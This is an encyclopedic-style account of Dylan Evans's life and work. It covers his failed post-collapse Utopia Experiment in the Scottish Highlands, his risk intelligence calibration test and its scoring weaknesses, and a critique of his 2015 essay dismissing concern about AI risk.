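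For some time it went well. Evans liked chopping wood in the sun, and he thought the work had an obvious point that office jobs lack, because the wood would keep him warm. New arrivals learned quickly. James Durston spent a month at the camp for *The Independent*, and Cryptoforest's *The utopia experiment* (2010) reproduces part of his report. After a week he was baking bread and cooking dinner for nine, and after two weeks he had built a bunk bed. In one week, another volunteer brought back chanterelles from the woods, mussels from the shore and rabbits killed on the road. Until then, Durston and the other volunteer on site had not thought of looking for food outside the garden.

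The group never fed itself completely. A volunteer writing in Off-Grid's *Whither The Utopia Experiment?* at the end of 2007 gives the best figure, saying that the camp had grown more than 90% of its own vegetables since late July. It also kept pigs and chickens and made its own jam, wine and beer. This is impressive for beginners on stony ground, but the figure covers only vegetables, and only the months when a Scottish garden produces most. Evans and the volunteers made frequent trips to Tesco for other food. He also once ordered 17 tons of logs from the Forestry Commission, and one of the yurts came from Mongolia.

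The rules left some questions open, such as whether the weekly supermarket run was allowed, according to Irish Tech News' *The Utopia Experiment*. The group did give up some things to fit the scenario, including soap, toothpaste and tea, which Scotland would not have after a collapse. The camp was therefore stricter about small comforts than about its food supply, which is the wrong priority for a test of self-sufficiency.

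### Disputes, and Evans's departure

Decisions about work caused much of the trouble. Evans proposed that everyone meet each evening to plan the next day. According to *Are we there yet?*, a sceptical review of the memoir from the University of Sydney, responses ranged from a complaint that planning was oppressive to a suggestion that they pray to the Great Spirit. Vegetarians quarrelled with meat-eaters. The first volunteer to arrive, whom Evans calls Adam, refused to follow any rota and hid communal food and tools in his yurt.

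In a radio feature by the producer Nancy Lopez, Evans says he overheard volunteers discussing how to punish Adam, and one suggested cutting off his hands. When another asked about the police, someone replied that society had collapsed, so there weren't any. Evans could not tell whether they were still acting. He said nothing and slipped away. He had imagined himself as a wise leader but found that he disliked giving orders.

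A reader who replied to Off-Grid's *Utopia project update*, and who seems to have known the camp well, gave a calmer account of that spring. The reader called the site's report of trouble superficial and said that one divisive volunteer had left in April after "some debate but minimal real conflict", and that much had gone well since.

Participants also disagreed about what the experiment was for. When Evans confided that his money was running out, the group's vegetable grower, whom he calls Agric, told him not to worry, because money would be useless within a month or so. Evans realised that Agric meant it. Other volunteers asked why they should go home after eighteen months if civilisation was about to fall. Evans had thought of himself as fairly fanatical, but they had become more fanatical than he was.

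About ten months after Evans arrived, he woke up in a yurt with rain dripping on him and wondered what he had done. He no longer believed in the experiment, and he had no home, job or savings to go back to. He became severely depressed and malnourished, and eventually left the camp to find a doctor. Psychiatrists detained him under the Mental Health Act for his own safety, and he spent about a month in hospital. One psychiatrist took his account of the experiment for a delusion until the staff found newspaper articles about it.

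When Evans came back and told the volunteers the experiment was over, they refused to leave. Evicting them would have taken months, so he packed his car early one morning while they were asleep and drove away with the cat. He announced the end of the experiment on 22 November 2007, less than halfway through its planned term. The volunteers carried on under the name Phoenix.

Evans explained publicly that he had "collected enough information" to learn what life would be like after a collapse. His later accounts make this hard to accept. He was ill, nearly broke and desperate to get away, and he has since described nothing like a research question that the group had finished answering. The volunteer who wrote about the ending for Off-Grid did not believe the explanation either. He guessed that Evans had changed almost everything in his life and then felt very uncomfortable in the new one. He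 still thanked Evans warmly, and argued that a year of bad news about oil, the economy and the climate had made the project more worthwhile.

### What Evans concluded

Evans was ashamed of the experiment for years and kept changing his mind about what it meant. By the time he published the memoir, he no longer believed in a "cosy catastrophe". He thought life after a collapse would be a nightmare and doubted he would want to survive one. He had also stopped believing that anyone could create a harmonious community, and said his biggest mistake was inviting other people.

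In the book, Evans contrasts the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought life without government was "nasty, brutish and short", with Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought civilisation had made people worse. He concludes that Hobbes was probably the better anthropologist and Rousseau perhaps the better philosopher. In his view, there was never a golden age to go back to, but technology can still harm people. He continued to think that modern life is full of needless stress and possessions, and that people who move off the grid have understandable reasons.

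Evans criticizes his own reasoning most harshly. He came to think that he had looked for a rational cause for his depression and found one in the state of the world. He told the Irish Examiner that his fascination with collapse deflected attention from "my own psychological private collapse". He also describes a "Noah syndrome" in some volunteers, who looked forward to a disaster that would prove them right.

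This explains why the idea gripped him, but it doesn't show that the idea was false, since a depressed person can still be right about threats such as soil erosion. To show that it was false, Evans needed reasons to think a collapse unlikely. By 2015 he had lowered his estimate of the chance of collapse to about 10% by the end of the century. If the risk is the same every year, his old estimate works out at nearly 7% a year and his new one at about 0.12%, less than a fiftieth of the old figure.

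The quiet years in between explain only a little of this change in his estimate. His old estimate still gave a better than even chance of getting from 2006 to 2015 without a collapse, so the absence of one was only mild evidence against it. He told Irish Tech News that the growth of renewable energy had made him more optimistic, and The Press and Journal that civilisation was more robust than he had thought. The banking crisis of 2008 supports the second point, since it was the sort of financial panic that empties the shops in his story, but the real shops stayed open. Very little of the case for the new estimate comes from events on the Black Isle.

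### The reviews

BBC Radio 4 serialised the memoir as its Book of the Week. Reviewers mostly admired Evans's candour and thought the plan had been foolish. In the Otago Daily Times' *Brave memoir about real experiment*, the scientist Cushla McKinney called the book "brave and insightful" and noted that Evans accepted most of the blame and acknowledged that many volunteers had found the experience rewarding. She thought he should have seen the problems coming. The Highlands might be a refuge in a warmer world, but in 2006 they were a poor place to farm while living in a yurt. The people who came were either convinced that the end was near or staying too briefly to care about the next harvest.

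The Spectator's *A perfect nightmare* (2015) is harsher. Its reviewer points out that the project attracted romantics when it needed plumbers and carpenters, and concludes from examples such as the Russian Revolution and Jonestown that plans for human happiness always fail. The first point is fair, and Evans makes it himself, but one badly organised camp is weak evidence for the second. Evans had no power over the volunteers, who were free to leave, and most left on schedule. The University of Sydney's reviewer complains more precisely that Evans had no master plan and assumed that a dozen strangers would cooperate out of good will and common sense.

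### Evidence from one camp

Life in the camp was easier than it would be after a real collapse, because the volunteers could buy food, have logs delivered and reach a hospital. Their hardships would therefore probably be worse then, and their successes are weaker evidence that a group could survive. A group that grows most of its vegetables but buys much of its other food from a supermarket has not shown that it could get through a failed harvest. Nobody attacked the camp either, although Evans's story included hostile strangers.

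On the other hand, real survivors would have far stronger motives. A volunteer who is going home in a fortnight has little reason to dig ground for next year and may not bother to settle a quarrel. Evans's pessimism about communities rests on weak evidence about neighbours who have to live together, because his volunteers were strangers who came and went, and he was both organiser and participant and spent some nights with his girlfriend in a cottage nearby.

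Evans also had only one group, so he could not separate the causes of what went wrong. He had been depressed before, in ordinary jobs, and might have become ill anyway. He compares the volunteers' growing belief in the collapse to the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards became cruel within days, and takes both as evidence that acting a part soon makes it feel real. But an advertisement for post-apocalyptic living attracts people who already expect an apocalypse. To distinguish the two explanations, he would have needed to ask the volunteers what they believed when they arrived and again when they left. To learn about self-sufficiency, he would have needed a record of everything the group ate and preferably a second camp that, unlike his, did not shop at Tesco.

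The camp does support some modest claims. Office workers can pick up basic skills in days, and beginners can grow a large share of their vegetables within a year if someone else pays for the land and makes up the shortfall. The group also outlasted its founder, which neither Evans nor his harsher critics would have predicted. Some years later, in an online question session about *The Utopia Experiment* on Product Hunt, Evans reported that nobody lived on the site any more, but that some former volunteers had bought or rented homes nearby and came every day or so to tend the vegetables.

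## Risk intelligence, Projection Point and the essay on AI risk, from 2008

After the Scottish camp, Evans moved to Ireland and lectured in behavioural science at University College Cork's School of Medicine from 2008 to 2011. In November 2009 he showed a colleague a scientific paper about the sex life of fruit bats, and she made a formal complaint. External investigators found that he had not meant to offend but that the incident met the university's definition of sexual harassment, and the university ordered counselling and two years of monitoring. The High Court later quashed these sanctions as "grossly disproportionate" but let the finding stand, according to The Irish Times' *UCC lecturer has sanctions quashed*.

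In these years Evans studied how well people estimate probabilities. He had been wrong about one himself when he gave civilisation an even chance of collapsing within ten years. In *Risk Intelligence*, Evans (2012) defines the term as the ability to estimate probabilities accurately, and says that it depends on knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. He illustrates overconfidence with an invented woman who tells her friend that she is 90 or 95% sure of each new boyfriend but has broken up with him two months later. His example of underconfidence is an army captain who is only 40 or 50% sure of his decisions, though his colonel agrees with nine out of ten of them.

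Evans separates this skill from risk appetite, the amount of danger a person is willing to accept for a reward. He considers appetite a matter of taste, unlike an estimate, which can be wrong. Most of the expert gamblers he interviewed neither loved nor hated risk, and he thinks this is a large part of why they gamble well.

### The test and its score

Psychologists had studied the same skill for decades under the name calibration. A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the statements she rates at 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other percentage. Evans and his friend Benjamin Jakobus put a calibration test online on 1 January 2010. It has fifty statements, such as "There are more people in the world than chickens", and the taker gives each a probability from 0% (certainly false) to 100% (certainly true) in steps of ten. The website then calculates a risk intelligence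 quotient, or RQ, between 0 and 100. Evans reported in a post for the Lifeboat Foundation (2010) that more than 30,000 people had taken the test by March 2010.

The book includes a paper version of the test with a scoring worksheet. For each percentage, the taker works out what share of the statements she gave that percentage were true, then subtracts the difference between the two figures from 100. She averages the results, giving more weight to the percentages she used more often, and converts the average to an RQ.

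Suppose she rates ten statements at 90% and seven are true, twenty at 60% and twelve are true, and twenty at 30% and eight are true. The gaps are 20 points, zero and 10 points. Weighted by the number of statements, the average gap is (10 × 20 + 20 × 0 + 20 × 10) ÷ 50, or 8 points, which leaves 92 before the conversion. She was overconfident at 90% and also at 30%, where more statements were true than she expected.

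Evans had 14,294 complete results after thirteen months, with an average RQ of 64. Nearly four-fifths of the participants were men, and all had chosen to take an online quiz, so the average may not describe the public well.

### How to score well without knowing anything

If half the statements are true, a person who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, even though her answers don't indicate which ones are true. Evans points this out himself and says such a person would score 100.

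One reader who commented on the blog post *Test if You Know What You Don't Know* (2010) took the test three times on the live website. Answering 50% throughout gave a score of about 51. Changing two easy answers to 100% raised it to 98, and changing the same two to 0% lowered it to 2. On the book's worksheet, two confident mistakes in fifty would add only about four points to the average gap, so the website seems to have used a different method. *Risk Quotient test* (Blackford, 2010) reproduces the site's results page, which explained the score by the area between the taker's curve on a graph and the diagonal line of perfect calibration. With such a curve, a percentage chosen for only two answers can affect the score as much as one chosen for 48.

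A milder version of the trick also worked for Rees (2012), who writes in *Test your risk intelligence*, an article for investors, that he answered 50% whenever he was unsure and 0% or 100% when he was certain. He scored 85, which put him in the top 4.6% of about 60,000 people. He then read on the results page that answering this way was an easy way to game the test.

Evans's remedy was a second number, the "K factor", named after John Keats and John Maynard Keynes. It gives one point for every answer other than 0%, 50% or 100%, and a low total suggests that the RQ may be unreliable. This identifies people who answer 50% to everything, but not those who alternate between 40% and 60% without reading the statements. Someone who did that on a balanced test would have a gap of about ten points and the highest possible K factor. The K factor also penalises people for being certain of things they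 know.

Fifty statements are also too few. If a perfectly calibrated person rates five of them at 70%, the closest she can come is three or four right, which is 60% or 80%, so she is ten points off either way. Her score depends more on luck the more carefully she spreads her answers across the scale.

Statisticians have a better remedy. Under a "proper" scoring rule, people expect to do best by stating what they really believe, as LessWrong's *Scoring Rules* explains. The log score, for example, penalizes a forecaster more the lower the probability he gave to what turned out to be true. With logarithms to base 2, a person who always answers 50% loses one point per statement. Someone who is always 90% sure one way or the other, and right nine times in ten, loses just under half a point on average. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better log score because he knows more.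 Evans wanted to keep knowledge out of the score, so a person who knows nothing can pass his test.

Some people who took the test objected to its name. One of Blackford's readers thought it measured how well people judge their own knowledge, and suggested "Self-Knowledge Quotient" instead. Evans would accept that description of the test, because he thinks judging one's own knowledge is central to estimating any probability. Whether the skill carries over from trivia to real risks is an empirical question.

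### Forecasters, doctors and bridge players

The book's evidence on this comes mostly from other researchers. When American weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time. When doctors in another study gave a 90% chance that a patient had pneumonia, only about 15% of those patients had it. The doctors might have been exaggerating to be safe, since a missed case can kill. To check this, the researchers asked the doctors to rate how good or bad each possible outcome would be, from −50 to +50. The doctors rated a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, so Evans concludes that they had misjudged the odds.

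Evans borrows the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein's explanation of why weather forecasters judge probabilities better than doctors. Forecasters answer the same question every day, have had to give their answers as percentages since 1965, and learn the next day whether they were right. Doctors face many different questions and may never see the patient again. Bridge players get practice similar to the forecasters'. In 1987 the Israeli psychologist Gideon Keren asked expert and amateur players to estimate, after the bidding, the chance that the contract would be made. Evans calculates an average RQ of 89 for the experts and 74 for the amateurs, who had also played for years.

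Training can supply the same kind of practice. In the 1970s Royal Dutch Shell found that when its new geologists gave a 40% chance of oil, only one or two wells in ten produced any. The company had them estimate the chances for past explorations and then told them the results. Evans reports that by the end of the training, about four in ten of the wells they gave a 40% chance struck oil.

These cases make a good argument for practice with quick feedback, but a weaker one for the online test. The weather forecasters did much worse when researchers gave them general-knowledge statements than when they forecast rain. Evans finds this encouraging, because it means that a profession can train its own members. But it also means that the test, which covers subjects such as stalagmites and Inca emperors, may be a poor measure of how well a banker judges loans.

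### Risk intelligence and IQ

Evans's boldest claim, that risk intelligence has nothing to do with IQ, rests on the study that first interested him in the subject. In the early 1980s the psychologists Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker followed thirty men who went to a Delaware racetrack almost every day, and asked them to estimate the chances of the horses in ten real races and fifty invented ones. The best of them combined as many as seven facts about a horse. One crane operator explained that a fast time meant little if the horse had stayed on the rail while others were fighting for position. The men's skill did not correlate with their IQ. Evans infers that the abilities involved are not part of general intelligence, and suggests adding risk intelligence to the eight kinds of intelligence that the psychologist Howard Gardner proposed.

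Thirty men are too few to establish this. With a sample of that size, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.36 to 0.36. The men had also spent years learning one sport, and long practice can make up for a lower IQ. Evans's own figures give another reason for doubt. In them, men's average RQ rose with each level of education, from about 59 for those with only primary schooling to about 67 for those with doctorates, and women's scores rose in the same way. Education and IQ are correlated, so one would expect a smaller rise if risk intelligence were wholly separate from IQ.

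*IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), a University of Bath study, tested the question on a much larger group, a nationally representative sample of 3,946 people in England aged over 50. They had estimated their own chances of survival. Those with higher IQs made substantially smaller errors, and their answers were less erratic. The result held when the analysis used genetic variants linked to IQ in place of test scores, a method meant to separate the effect of IQ from other differences between people. Survival is only one subject, and few people get any practice at estimating it. Perhaps IQ matters most there and least at the racetrack. If so, the finding about the gamblers would still hold, but the general claim that Evans drew from it would not.

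### The prediction game and the business

Evans saw early on that he needed to connect the quiz with real forecasting. In 2010 he and Jakobus set up a "prediction game" in the same format, with statements about the coming year. Players gave probabilities that Greece would default on its debt, that Gorillaz would release an album and that *The New York Times* would announce that aliens had landed.

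According to an appendix to the book, the rank correlation between the game and the original test was 0.185 among the 132 people compared. A correlation this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the two scores were unrelated, so there is probably a slight connection. Differences in one ranking account for about 3% of the differences in the other. The small number of statements in each test adds noise and may hide a stronger link. Even so, the game gave employers little reason to pick forecasters by their RQ. Like the original test, it measured calibration, so a cautious player could do well without being able to predict events.

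Projection Point, the company that grew out of the website, kept the basic test free and charged for specialised ones in sports, finance, security and military matters, according to SafetyRisk's *How to Test Your Risk Intelligence Quotient*. Offering specialised tests fits the evidence that calibration depends on the subject. Evans also worked as a consultant. His first client, a medium-sized British company that approached him in March 2010, had been rating each risk as low, medium or high. He persuaded its risk team to use percentages and sums of money instead, and gave them a version of the test about their own business, with statements such as "Hackers will access confidential client data this month".

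Over four months, the team overestimated most dangers but badly underestimated project delays. Evans helped the company work out standard corrections for these errors. He reports that the team's RQ scores rose, and that six months later the company was wasting less time on unlikely risks and setting aside less money for emergencies. He had no comparison group, and a smaller emergency budget is an improvement only if emergencies are less likely than people had thought. The finding about delays is more convincing because the team had committed to numerical estimates that later proved wrong.

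### "The Great AI Swindle"

In January 2015 the website Edge published nearly 200 short essays answering the question "What do you think about machines that think?" Evans, who had worked on robots, wrote about the people who feared such machines. In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) calls worry about superintelligent machines "the smart person's Kool Aid", a foolishness that afflicts only the very clever. He argues that the century holds many risks that are more pressing and more probable, though he does not say that such machines would be harmless.

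Evans expects people worried about AI to reply that the other risks already get plenty of attention, and that even a very small chance of human extinction deserves some thought. He answers with Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Suppose the wallet holds £100 and Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in a billion. Once the promise exceeds £100 billion, the expected gain is larger than the loss, and under the usual rule for rational choice, he should hand over the wallet.

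Evans thinks the case for work on AI risk has the same form. Its defenders multiply a tiny chance of success by billions of imaginary future people living enormously long and happy lives, so any donation looks like a bargain. He adds that some of the argument's most vocal supporters were the first to identify this problem.

Pascal's mugging is a real problem for decision theory, and Evans is right to distrust an argument that would work equally well for any threat, however far-fetched. But the problem arises only when the probability is tiny. A man who believes his house has a one in ten chance of burning down this year has an ordinary reason to buy an extinguisher. The argument for taking AI risk seriously also doesn't depend on counting imaginary future people. About seven billion people were alive in 2015, so a 1% chance of killing them all amounts to an expected 70 million deaths.

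Everything therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and Evans gives no figure. This omission is surprising because in *Risk Intelligence* he criticised defenders of the precautionary principle, who would restrict new technologies whenever harm is possible, for refusing to estimate how probable the harm was. He wrote that an educated guess is much better than no probability at all. He also estimated such a risk himself, putting the chance of a collapse of civilisation by the end of the century at about 10%.

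Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at several per cent may be badly wrong, but Evans would have to dispute the estimate itself to show that, and Pascal's mugging doesn't help him do so.

Evans's one fallback, mentioned only in passing, is that even if the danger is large, a particular organisation might have very little chance of preventing it. This is a fair challenge to any group asking for money, which should have to explain how its work would make a difference. It is a weaker objection to the work as a whole, since any one donation to disease research is also unlikely to be the one that produces the cure.

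He also leaves half of the expected reply unanswered, and that half doesn't depend on astronomical rewards. If other dangers already attract far more money and talent, an extra researcher may do more good working on the neglected one, even if it is somewhat less probable.

The rest of the essay is about motives. Evans thinks that clever people accept the argument because it flatters them to be among the few who might save humanity. He also says that it brings in money, as wealthy donors have funded new organisations that divert philanthropy from better causes. He offers no evidence of anyone's vanity. The financial interest is a good reason to check the claims with care, but a person paid to warn of a danger can still be right about it. Likewise, Evans was running a company that sold help with judging risks, and this doesn't refute what he says about overconfident doctors.

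His only outside evidence is that GiveWell, a non-profit that evaluates charities by their cost-effectiveness, refused to endorse any of the organisations concerned. That is evidence about whether they were a good use of money in 2015, but weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because nobody can measure the results of preventing an unprecedented event as they can the results of a health programme. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that began as part of GiveWell, later made the risks of advanced AI one of its main causes.

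### Later work

By the time the essay appeared, Evans had left university teaching and moved to Guatemala. In 2015 he was working on a novel set in the region. From 2019 to 2023 he worked for Mindlab International, a market research agency in Brighton, first as an account manager and then as head of internal research.
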